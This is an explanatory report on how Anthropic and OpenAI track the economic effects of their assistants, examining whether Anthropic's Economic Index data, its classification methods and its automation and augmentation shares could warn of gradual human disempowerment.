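# AI companies' tracking of economic impact as a response to structural AI risk

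## What danger is economic tracking meant to reveal?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish data on how people use their AI assistants, Claude and ChatGPT, for work. Much of this is usage data, which the companies produce by using software to classify what people ask an assistant to do and reporting the results in aggregate. Both companies also support economists who study how AI affects jobs and productivity. Some AI safety researchers fear that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, a slower and broader harm than unemployment. Whether the companies' data could give early warning depends on what exactly that harm is and how it would come about.

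The tracking efforts are recent. OpenAI (2024) named Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor, as its first chief economist in October 2024. Anthropic (2025) launched the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring analysis of the work people do with Claude, on February 10, 2025. Anthropic (2025) added the Economic Futures Program, which supports research and policy proposals, on June 27. OpenAI (2025) published its first productivity analysis, by Chatterji and its Economic Research team, on July 22. The announcements are mostly about jobs, productivity and growth, though OpenAI's July text also mentions the possibility of "greater concentration of wealth and power for the few."

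### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of the vocabulary for the broader harm comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Most analysts at the time sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that failed, when the chain is often much longer.

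They proposed a third perspective, which they called structural. Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any single accident or misuse. Their example is the railroads of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking train schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railroads mattered.

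Removing a malicious user prevents the misuse, and a more patient engineer is less likely to cause an accident. But changing one person's behavior barely changes a structural risk, because everyone else still faces the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

An accident can also have a structural cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

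Labor displacement appears only briefly in the 2019 essay, in a list of possible structural harms that also includes monopoly and the erosion of privacy, but it fits the definition well. When a firm replaces a clerk with software, the firm hasn't misused the software and the software hasn't malfunctioned. If that firm chose not to do so, its rivals would still have the same reason to replace their own clerks. Structural risk has since become a standard category. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside misuse and misalignment as a common class of AI risk.

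### From replaced workers to lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) developed this kind of worry into a full argument. Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them step by step. Unlike the more familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover, it does not require any AI system to scheme or seize anything.

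Economies, governments and cultures today give people a fair amount of what they want, though with many failures. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two mechanisms. First, people steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems need human labor and thought to run, which ties them to human interests even when nobody is steering. For example, a state that needs skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that recruits soldiers from its population cannot treat that population too badly, because soldiers can refuse orders. This second, implicit mechanism is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human labor.

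If AI does more and more of the work, the implicit mechanism weakens because the need for human workers shrinks. The deliberate one weakens too, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money to withhold. Elections might continue while officials rely on AI systems to draft the laws and to explain what the law is. The nearest historical parallel in the paper is the rentier state, where the government lives on oil revenue or similar income and depends less on taxing its citizens, so it can listen to them less. The parallel is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which shows that the outcome is not automatic.

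AI could also strengthen incentives that already harm people. If a business profits from content that exploits human weaknesses, a more capable system will find those weaknesses faster.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the different parts of society will correct each other, with the state restraining the market and public opinion restraining the state. One system can influence another harmfully as easily as helpfully. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone out of the profits, people keep their incomes, but they rely on the state's payments while the state no longer relies on their taxes, so their loss of economic influence becomes a loss of political influence. Competition also pushes companies and governments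 to use more AI, so there may be no unaffected system left to restrain the others.

At the end of this process, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes." Kulveit and colleagues think this condition would be permanent and could lead to human extinction.

This argument is based on mechanisms and historical cases, without any measurement of disempowerment. It depends heavily on Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that AI will compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including deciding what work to do. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which sum to do. If a large and necessary part of the work stays human, the implicit mechanism survives to that extent, and the later steps of the argument become much weaker.

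### The economic channel

The paper begins its discussion of the economy with two figures for the United States. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. People do most of the work of production and spend their pay on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. For example, a customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all find it worthwhile to supply it, and her money comes mainly from her own work. If AI labor replaces human labor, money stops flowing mainly to workers, so households have less to spend and firms have less reason to produce for them.

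Neither figure is as steady as the paper suggests. Consumer spending rose from about 60% of GDP from the early 1950s through the 1970s to 67.9% in 2024, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Labor's share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That figure can't be compared directly with the paper's 60%, because the Bureau's series covers only nonfarm business, about three quarters of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. But the Bureau's own measure has still fallen substantially, from 65% in the early 1950s, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

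AI alone cannot have caused a decline in the labor share that stretches over seventy years. As the labor share of nonfarm business fell by about twelve points, American consumer spending rose by about eight points as a share of GDP. Households also live on pensions, dividends, government benefits and credit, and over this range those sources were enough to keep spending up. The American record so far therefore does not show the link that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a falling labor share cuts what households can buy unless redistribution changes on an unprecedented scale, though that link may well hold if the labor share falls toward zero.

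On this account, ordinary business would push it toward zero. The paper describes four pressures on firms and investors, of which competition is the most direct. Once AI systems make faster and better decisions about investment or supply chains, companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to those that don't. This pushes companies to delegate, which here means leaving a task, or the decisions within it, to an AI system. Scale adds to the pressure, because training a human expert takes years and produces one expert, while copying a model takes only computing power. Regulation widens the difference in cost, because employers owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, and owe AI systems none of these.

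The fourth pressure comes from expectations. If students and employers believe that AI will soon do a certain kind of work, they have less reason to learn or teach it. People then become less skilled at that work, which makes AI more likely to replace them. This can begin before AI can do the work at all, so tracking only what AI already does would miss the start of the decline.

How bad the result would be depends on whether people become poor. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays workers 60 of them, and some years later it produces 1,000 and pays them 120. Workers can buy twice as much, but their share has dropped from 60% to 12%. Income from capital, public redistribution or a universal basic income could make households richer still. But a growing share of the economy's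 investment would go to things like computing infrastructure, and people would have less and less say in it.

The labor share cannot show whether influence is passing to AI systems. Part of the 880 units that do not go to workers might belong to human shareholders, in which case influence has moved from some people to others. That would be a serious but different problem, and the labor share would be the same in both cases.

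Absolute disempowerment is the more extreme case, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by the usual measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop making resource-intensive goods for human customers because other buyers pay more. Kulveit and colleagues add that some things, especially entertainment, could be abundant at the same time, so a person might have endless virtual company but be unable to afford necessities.

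Relative disempowerment is much harder to notice than the other kind, because GDP would be growing and most people would feel prosperous. Wages might not reveal it either. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before automation is complete. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but if something like it is right, several years of good wage figures would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

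### Four tests for an early-warning indicator

An early-warning indicator is a measure that moves before the harm does, early enough and clearly enough for someone to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues ask for such indicators, and they list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised among the questions that research has yet to answer. Two of the works above help to say what an indicator would need. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that collective rules for AI work only if the parties define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on what counts as going too far, can detect when somebody does, and have enough political power to punish it. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and they count lagging indicators among the ways in which the sensing can fail. Put together, these give four tests:

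1. The measure tracks the right quantity.
2. It moves before the harm.
3. It has a threshold.
4. It reaches someone able to act.

The quantity of interest is human influence. The official labor share, for example, captures one source of it, earned income, but leaves out who makes the decisions inside firms and omits culture and the state altogether.

The Bureau published its third-quarter figure on November 5, about five weeks after the quarter ended, which is quick for official statistics. However, the Indeed Hiring Lab reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau has since revised its data on output and pay back to 2021, so part of the apparent drop to 53.0% may be due to revision. A larger problem is that total pay falls only after employers have acted. A useful warning has to come early enough to leave time for a response before the harm occurs, and a response that needs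 legislation can take years.

The labor share has no threshold, meaning a level or rate of change that people agree on in advance as the point where concern should turn into action. The first-quarter and third-quarter figures were each a record low when they came out, but a record low does not show that the share is too low.

The last test is harder to pass for a structural risk than for most others. Anyone can read the Bureau's release, but a single company that slowed its use of AI in response would mostly lose business to competitors. The warning has to reach somebody who can change the behavior of many firms, such as a legislature, a regulator or a group of companies with a binding agreement. Gradual disempowerment also limits the time for acting on a warning, because people may lose some of their ability to respond. Voters can press their government to act while it still depends on taxes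 from their work, but they would have much less leverage once it had switched to taxing AI profits.

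## How does Anthropic turn Claude conversations into economic data?

Official figures such as the labor share show a change only after employers have made it. Anthropic collects its data earlier, when someone asks Claude for help with work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) introduced the method, and later editions of the Anthropic Economic Index have kept most of it.

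Suppose a florist pastes a month of sales records and a bank statement into Claude and asks why the totals differ. Claude finds an invoice that she entered twice. After the conversation ends, a few more steps turn it into a tiny part of a published percentage about bookkeeping.

### From a conversation to an occupation

The florist's conversation first has to be in the sample. For their main analysis, Handa and colleagues sampled one million conversations from the week of December 16 to 23, 2024, all from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the chat service for individuals. They left out business subscriptions and the API, the programming interface through which businesses build a model into their own software. If the florist had worked for a chain with Claude inside its accounting system, her request would not have counted. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues,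 2025) added API data in September 2025.

Anthropic analyzes the million chats without any employee reading them, using a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations" (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio prompts Claude to extract attributes of each conversation, such as its topic or language. It then turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and groups those that are close together. Finally, a model writes a title and a summary for each group. Running this on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

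Grouping conversations from the bottom up can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. However, the Economic Index has to be comparable with job statistics, so Handa and colleagues mostly used Clio to sort conversations into an existing list.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Claude leaves out private details when it summarizes a conversation, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, the model that describes each group also leaves out private details, and a last check removes any description that still contains them. "Private" covers small organizations as well as people, so Clio should also remove the name of the florist's shop. Because the output is free text, Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to guarantee privacy mathematically, so they relied on testing. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups.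 *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might still extract private information from this kind of output.

Handa and colleagues matched conversations to O\*NET, the US government's database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. A small model first applied a generous filter, keeping any conversation that could "possibly involve an occupational task". Of the conversations that passed, 23% were not for work, but Handa and colleagues kept them, reasoning that most still resembled something people do for a living. Planning your own meals, for example, is close to what a dietitian does. The index therefore counts the kinds of task that people are paid to do, even when the user isn't doing them for work.

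O\*NET's 19,530 tasks are too many to fit in one prompt, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange them in a tree, with 12 broad groups divided into 474 narrower ones that contain the tasks. To classify a conversation, Claude picks the best broad group, then the best narrower group within it, and then a single task. The florist's conversation might go to business and finance, then to financial records, then to a task about reconciling accounts. If Claude picks the wrong broad group, it can't correct the mistake in later steps. Many conversations fit several tasks, but the results were similar when Handa and colleagues allowed up to three per conversation.

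Anthropic next assigns the tasks to occupations. When several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of the count. If bookkeepers and auditors share the florist's task, for example, each gets half a conversation, even if one occupation employs ten times as many people as the other. Anthropic then groups the occupations into broad categories and adds up their counts. In the first paper, computer and mathematical occupations had the largest share, with 37.2% of conversations.

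Anthropic publishes only totals, and only for tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Outside researchers can download the results from Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), an open dataset, but they cannot reclassify the underlying conversations.

### What it means for a task to appear

Handa and colleagues also counted how many of each occupation's tasks appear in the data. If an occupation has 20 tasks and 5 of them pass the threshold, its coverage is 25%. Coverage doesn't measure hours worked, so it would be 25% whether those five tasks fill most of the week or are forms filled in once a month.

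Physical therapists, for example, are at exactly this level. The data include their research and patient education tasks but not hands-on treatment, which most people would consider the main part of the job.

About 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, about 11% had at least half, and about 4% had at least three quarters. The 36% is a share of occupations, not of workers or of work. A task counts as covered if it appears in at least 15 of every million conversations worldwide, and some of those conversations may come from people outside the occupation. A task can therefore count as covered even if nearly everyone who does it for a living has never used Claude.

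Coverage also depends on the size of the sample. If a task comes up once in every 100,000 conversations, a sample of one million would contain about ten examples, which would usually be too few to meet the threshold. A sample of two million would contain about twenty, which would usually be enough. Coverage could therefore rise because Anthropic looked at more conversations, even if nobody changed how they work. Anthropic's later measure of observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people are already seen doing with AI, also starts from counting tasks.

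### Five ways of working with Claude

The florist's conversation gets one label for the task she wanted done and another for how she and Claude divided the work. Handa and colleagues defined five patterns for the second label, and Claude assigns each conversation to the one that best describes it.

In a directive conversation, the user hands over a complete task with minimal interaction, as the florist did. In a feedback loop, the user mainly tells Claude what happened, as the florist would have done if Claude had written her a spreadsheet formula and she had kept pasting in the error messages. Both patterns count as automation.

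The other three count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user refines what Claude produces, for example by asking for a table of the differences and then asking Claude to split it by week. In learning, the user wants to understand something, such as how to reconcile accounts. In validation, the user has already done the work and asks Claude to check it.

In the first paper, 43% of conversations were classified as automation and 57% as augmentation. Claude can answer "None" when no pattern fits. The January 2026 edition gives slightly lower figures for the start of 2025, 41% and 56%, apparently because it includes these unclassified conversations in the total.

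It is debatable whether a feedback loop is automation. Somebody who pastes in ten error messages is busy the whole time, but mostly relaying information between Claude and the computer. Nearly all feedback-loop conversations were about coding and debugging. An agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human input, can run the code itself, so nobody has to relay the errors. The same work would then probably count as directive instead of a feedback loop, and the automation share would stay the same.

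The distinction between feedback loops and task iteration matters more, because feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation. The first paper's instructions separate them fairly clearly by whether the user is relaying information from outside the chat (a feedback loop) or saying what they want changed (task iteration). But in its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which looks like task iteration under the 2025 definitions. One example does not prove that the classifier changed. If it did start labeling more task iteration as feedback loops, however, the automation share would rise even if people's behavior stayed the same.

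### How often the labels are wrong

Handa and colleagues had human raters check the labels on two sets of 150 conversations. The raters found the task label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of single O\*NET tasks. They agreed with Claude's choice among the five patterns 90.7% of the time.

These are good scores, but the test was fairly small and easy. With only 150 conversations, chance alone could plausibly put the true figure behind 90.7% anywhere from about 85% to 94%. The raters judged labels that Claude had already chosen, which tends to produce more agreement than labeling from scratch. The conversations all came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback on them, because its researchers are allowed to read those. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from ordinary ones.

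To see what errors do to a published figure, take another made-up example. Suppose the true automation share is 40%, and the classifier is right 85% of the time in both directions. It correctly labels 85% of the automated conversations, which gives 34% of the total. It also wrongly labels 15% of the others as automated, which adds 9%. The reported share is therefore 43%:

0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.43

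With a million conversations, random sampling error in such a share is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the three-point error remains however large the sample is.

Errors like these also hide part of any change. If the true share rose from 40% to 50%, the reported share would go from 43% to 50%, so a rise of ten points would look like seven. This is arguably worse for an early-warning indicator than being a few points off, because it understates the change people are watching for.

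The classifier may mislabel automated conversations at a different rate than it mislabels others. If it labeled 95% of automated conversations correctly but only 80% of the others, a true automation share of 40% would be measured as 50%. The 90.7% is an overall rate across all five patterns and doesn't separate these two kinds of mistake. It also counts some mistakes that don't affect the automation share, such as confusing learning with validation.

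As a second check, Handa and colleagues had Clio group about 2.8 million conversations by topic, matched whole groups to O\*NET tasks, and compared the results with those from matching conversations one by one. The two methods agreed closely on broad occupational categories, with a correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The second sample covered different weeks and skipped the filter for occupational tasks, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. But Handa and colleagues also give a more basic reason for the disagreement, which is that O\*NET has many nearly identical tasks, such as two entries about diagnosing faults in computer systems, and a conversation can reasonably go to either. This is how raters could accept 86% of the task labels even though the two methods often disagreed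 about which tasks were common. The results for broad categories are therefore reasonably reliable, but rankings of single tasks are much less so.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats, which a model wrote to fit known topics. Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Real chats are probably messier than these artificial ones.

All of this relies on Claude to classify conversations that Claude took part in, so switching to a newer model can change the results. Appel and colleagues tested this on their data from August 2025. The automation share was 49% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier and 45% with the older Sonnet 3.7. They still found a rise in directive use with the older model. But the four-point difference is as large as the fall in automation that Anthropic reported for the following three months, and Anthropic changed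 the classifier again between those two measurements. Anthropic describes these effects as usually modest. The best remedy is to run the old and new models on the same conversations and publish both results, as Appel and colleagues did.

### The economic primitives

A task label and an interaction pattern still leave out a lot. "Debugging" could mean fixing one line or reorganizing a whole program, and these would affect demand for programmers very differently. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added five "economic primitives", simple measures that Claude produces by answering set questions about each conversation.

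Task complexity is mainly an estimate of how long the task would take, with and without AI. Skill covers the education needed to understand the user's request and Claude's answer, and whether the user could have managed alone. Purpose separates work, coursework and personal use. AI autonomy is how much of the decision-making the user leaves to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Success is whether Claude completed the task, in Claude's own assessment. Anthropic compared two kinds of request on Claude.ai to show how the measures behave:

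| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a professional would need without AI | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Skill | Years of education needed to understand the text | about 13.8 | 9.1 to 9.4 |
| Skill | How often users could have done it alone | 82% | 96% |
| Purpose | Share of conversations that are for work | 64% | 17% |
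| AI autonomy | Freedom to make decisions, from 1 to 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Success | Share of tasks completed | 61% | 78% |

Autonomy is the primitive most relevant to the worry about lost influence, and it differs from automation. If you ask Claude to translate a paragraph into French, you hand over the entire task, so the conversation counts as automation. But autonomy is low, because the original text determines most of the answer and leaves Claude little to decide. API users automate much more than Claude.ai users, but Claude.ai users give Claude more autonomy on average.

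Anthropic tested the new classifiers against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of Claude.ai conversations with user feedback. For the API, it used internal and artificial data. It dropped the classifiers that did badly, and found that a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than an elaborate one. Anthropic claims "directional accuracy" for the remaining nine, meaning that a higher score should usually go with more of what the classifier measures. It warns that none of the measures is exact.

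Two of these estimates have some support from data outside the conversations. Claude's time estimates correlate with how long software tasks actually took, and its education estimates correlate with the education of workers in the matching occupations. However, a correlation can be high even if every time estimate is 50% too long.

Success is harder to check because Claude sees only the conversation, which can show whether the florist thanked it but not whether her books balanced the next morning. Anthropic can now use the measure to weight an occupation's tasks by how well Claude does them and how much they matter to the job. In the imaginary occupation with 25% coverage, five minor tasks that Claude often gets wrong would then count for much less than five central ones it does well. But the weighted figure depends on Claude judging its own work accurately.

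### Continuous sampling, outputs and autonomy

Anthropic changed its methods because, by June 2026, people were using Claude less for short chats and more for long tasks that it carries out as an agent. Much of this work happens in Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and in Cowork, a similar product for general office work.

Anthropic now samples some conversations every day, whereas earlier editions relied on samples from a single week. A single week can mislead because usage varies over the week and the year. Personal use makes up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and almost 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The first paper's main sample came from the week before Christmas, and later editions used weeks in August and November, so some of the differences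 between those editions may be seasonal.

Continuous sampling lets Anthropic notice a change within days. Outside researchers get less detail because the company released the data as monthly totals.

A second addition is a classifier that sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 types. It found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Output types help distinguish requests that involve similar tasks. For the florist, an explanation of the mismatch and a corrected set of accounts might both count as reconciling records, but only the corrected accounts could replace something she would otherwise pay for.

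The output labels also let Anthropic compare autonomy scores for the same kind of product across tools. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output it compared. The average gap was 0.37 points on the five-point scale, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they produced the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

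Part of the gap arises because Claude Code sessions use more capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that all used the Sonnet model. So the autonomy score can rise because people switch products, even if the model stays the same. The size of the 0.37-point gap is also hard to interpret, because averaging the scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

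### What a conversation cannot show

Better classifiers would not remove every problem, because some of the relevant facts are not in the conversation at all.

Anthropic does not see what people do with Claude's answers after they leave the chat. A user might check every line or use the answer unchecked. Handa and colleagues point out that users may revise the text, in which case the true share of augmentation is higher than the reported one. The true share could also be lower, because someone might go back and forth with Claude for an hour, which counts as augmentation, and then set up a template so that nobody has to think about the task again.

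The API data have a more severe version of this problem. Each record contains a single request and its response, and Anthropic cannot link one request to the next. Suppose a company's agent sends 200 requests while processing an insurance claim, and the sample includes one from the middle. The classifier would probably label that instruction and answer directive, but the record would not show whether an employee approved the final decision. This gap matters because Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitive pressure to delegate is strongest in businesses.

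Finally, a task label does not reveal the user's job. The florist's usage is counted half under bookkeepers and half under auditors, with none under florists. In 2026, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage through the same privacy-preserving system. The results suggest that such mismatches are common. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of the sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that managers use Claude for tasks other than management. The survey doesn't represent all Claude users or all workers, but sampling alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

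This makes it difficult to interpret a rise in any one occupation's numbers. More conversations about bookkeeping could mean that bookkeepers are working faster with Claude, or that florists have stopped paying bookkeepers and use Claude instead. The published count would be the same in both cases.

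## What do Anthropic's readings show about how much work people hand over?

The split between automation and augmentation avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't depend on who the user is. If someone hands Claude a whole set of accounts to reconcile, the conversation counts as automation whether that person is a bookkeeper or a florist. The automation share, the percentage of classified conversations that count as automation, is therefore the closest thing in the Economic Index to a measure of delegation over time.

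Anthropic has reported on the split five times for Claude.ai and three times for the API. Handa and colleagues published the first reading in February 2025. Anthropic (2025) published another in March, using conversations from the eleven days after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three more followed between September 2025 and March 2026.

| Edition | Sample | Product | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
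| February 2025 | December 16–23, 2024 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 43% | 57% |
| March 2025 | 11 days in February and March 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | about 43% | 57% |
| September 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 49% | 47% |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | API | 77% | 12% |
| January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max) | 45% | 52% |
| January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | API | about 75% | – |
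| March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai | – | slightly higher |
| March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | API | sharply lower | slightly higher |

From September 2025 onward, the totals include unclassified conversations, so the comparable figures for the first reading are 41% automation and 56% augmentation. For February 2026, Anthropic describes the changes in words and gives the exact shares only in its charts.

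Anthropic's June 2026 report adds monthly data for the API and for chat and Cowork combined, but its main text gives no new overall automation share. A future figure for chat and Cowork combined would not be directly comparable with the Claude.ai rows in the table, because Cowork adds agent tasks to ordinary chats. Anthropic last updated the index's public dashboard on June 26, 2026, and no newer edition seems to have appeared by late November. Its more recent economic research uses other methods, such as the interviews at 58 companies in *Working with AI* (2026).

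### Why the automation share rose in 2025

The automation share had risen eight points to 49% by August 2025 because of directive conversations, whose share went from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Since directive use grew by more than automation as a whole, feedback loops, the other kind of automation, must have shrunk by about four points, from roughly 14% to 10%.

Software work probably explains much of this. Appel and colleagues found that creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If a program works on the first attempt, the user has no error messages to paste back, so a conversation that would have been a feedback loop becomes a directive one.

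Appel and colleagues suggest that the rest of the increase may have come from models becoming good enough to satisfy people on the first attempt, users learning to trust Claude with whole tasks, or different people starting to use Claude. They point out that the reason matters for workers. If better models expand the range of tasks that people automate, the workers who do those tasks are more likely to lose them. If users are learning to delegate, those who adapt best may see more demand for their work and higher pay.

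Later data count against the learning explanation. In February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the longer-standing users iterated more and gave fewer directive instructions. This contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. Experience may not explain the difference, since early adopters may be more technical and the sample excludes people who gave up on Claude. But if the pattern is real, an influx of new users would raise the automation share even if nobody changed their habits.

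Claude's growth in new countries could have the same effect. Appel and colleagues found that people automate less in countries with high Claude use per person, even after adjusting for differences in tasks. They call this somewhat counterintuitive and can only speculate about the cause.

Some of the rise also comes from the classifier. Anthropic used a different version of Claude to label the conversations in each of the first four editions: 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With the March version, the automation share was 45% in August, compared with 42% or 43% in March, depending on how unclassified conversations are counted. That is a rise of two or three points, less than half the published rise.

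Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose across a wide range of occupational categories, so the increase was not just a result of people bringing different tasks. They also investigated Utah, where the directive share was far above average and a notable fraction of use looked like coordinated abuse. They believe this did not drive their overall findings, but the data can include scripts as well as people.

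### Why augmentation recovered

By November 2025, the directive share had fallen to 32% and augmentation was ahead again. The change came mainly from task iteration and appeared across many kinds of work. Anthropic suggests that new features may have encouraged more collaboration, since Claude could now create files, remember things between conversations and follow customized workflows. It is plausible that people ask for more changes to a finished slide deck than to a paragraph of text, but Anthropic presents no test of this explanation.

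The sample had also changed. It now included Max, a more expensive plan, and came from a week in term time instead of the August holidays. Students are probably not the main reason for the recovery, though, because someone doing coursework often wants an explanation, and learning conversations contributed much less to the change than task iteration did.

Coding also became slightly less common on Claude.ai, where computer and mathematical tasks fell from about 37% of conversations in August to 34% in November. In the March 2025 data, conversations about these tasks split almost evenly between automation and augmentation, while most other categories leaned more toward augmentation. If coding conversations are ten percentage points more likely than others to count as automation, a three-point drop in their share would lower the automation share by only 0.3 points, compared with the published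 fall of four points.

Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still toward automation and that the August figure had exaggerated its speed. Its evidence is a rise from 41% to 45% over eleven months, but a change of classifier had moved the August figure by the same amount, so the rise is weak support for a trend in either direction.

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, this time because of small increases in learning and validation. The user base was changing quickly. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because some students were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

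At the same time, users gave Claude slightly more autonomy to make decisions. Augmentation and autonomy can rise together. For example, someone planning a party might exchange ten messages with Claude and still let it choose the food, music and games.

### Why businesses automate more through the API

API customers hand over far more of their tasks than Claude.ai users do. In August 2025, automation made up 77% of API use overall. Appel and colleagues also looked at each O\*NET task separately and found that automation was more common than augmentation for 97% of tasks in the API data, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

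Most of this difference follows from what the API is for. Suppose a company receives a thousand invoices a day. Its software sends each one to Claude, which extracts the amount and the due date, and the software puts them straight into the accounts, with nobody there to ask Claude for changes. The sampling method probably adds to the difference, since a single request and response can't show much back-and-forth even if the full exchange had plenty.

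In November the API's automation share was still about three quarters, and the directive share was 64%, twice that of Claude.ai. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of API records, up three percentage points since August. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses are automating routine work such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling.

By February 2026, two other uses had at least doubled their share of API records. One was sales outreach, which includes researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was automated trading, where Claude monitors markets and proposes specific investments. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate decisions in areas including investment, so the growth in automated trading is the sort of change their argument predicts. However, both shares may still be small. In November, writing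 cold sales emails to other businesses made up only 0.47% of API records.

Surprisingly, automation in the API data "decreased sharply" in the same February sample. A change in what the sample contained is a more likely explanation than businesses taking work back from Claude. Anthropic notes that Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic, and that it splits a coding job into many smaller requests, each labeled separately. If a programmer delegates a whole login page, a classifier that sees only the request to read one file may not recognize the delegation.

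Anthropic's wording offers some support for this, since it describes the fall in API automation as sharp and the rise in API augmentation as slight. If both descriptions are accurate, augmentation rose by much less than automation fell, so the share of requests that fit neither pattern must have grown. One would expect that if the sample contained more fragments of larger jobs, but not if people had gone back to working closely with Claude.

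### The same output with less involvement

The June 2026 report avoids part of this problem by comparing whole Claude Code sessions with chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic measured autonomy instead of the automation share. Claude Code's autonomy score was 0.37 points higher, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output.

Blog posts take 13 rounds in chat and one prompt in Claude Code. Scripts and code snippets also show a large difference between the two products, at 0.53 points. People make different things with each product, which accounts for the remaining third of Claude Code's lead. An app or a website leaves Claude many more choices than a calculation does.

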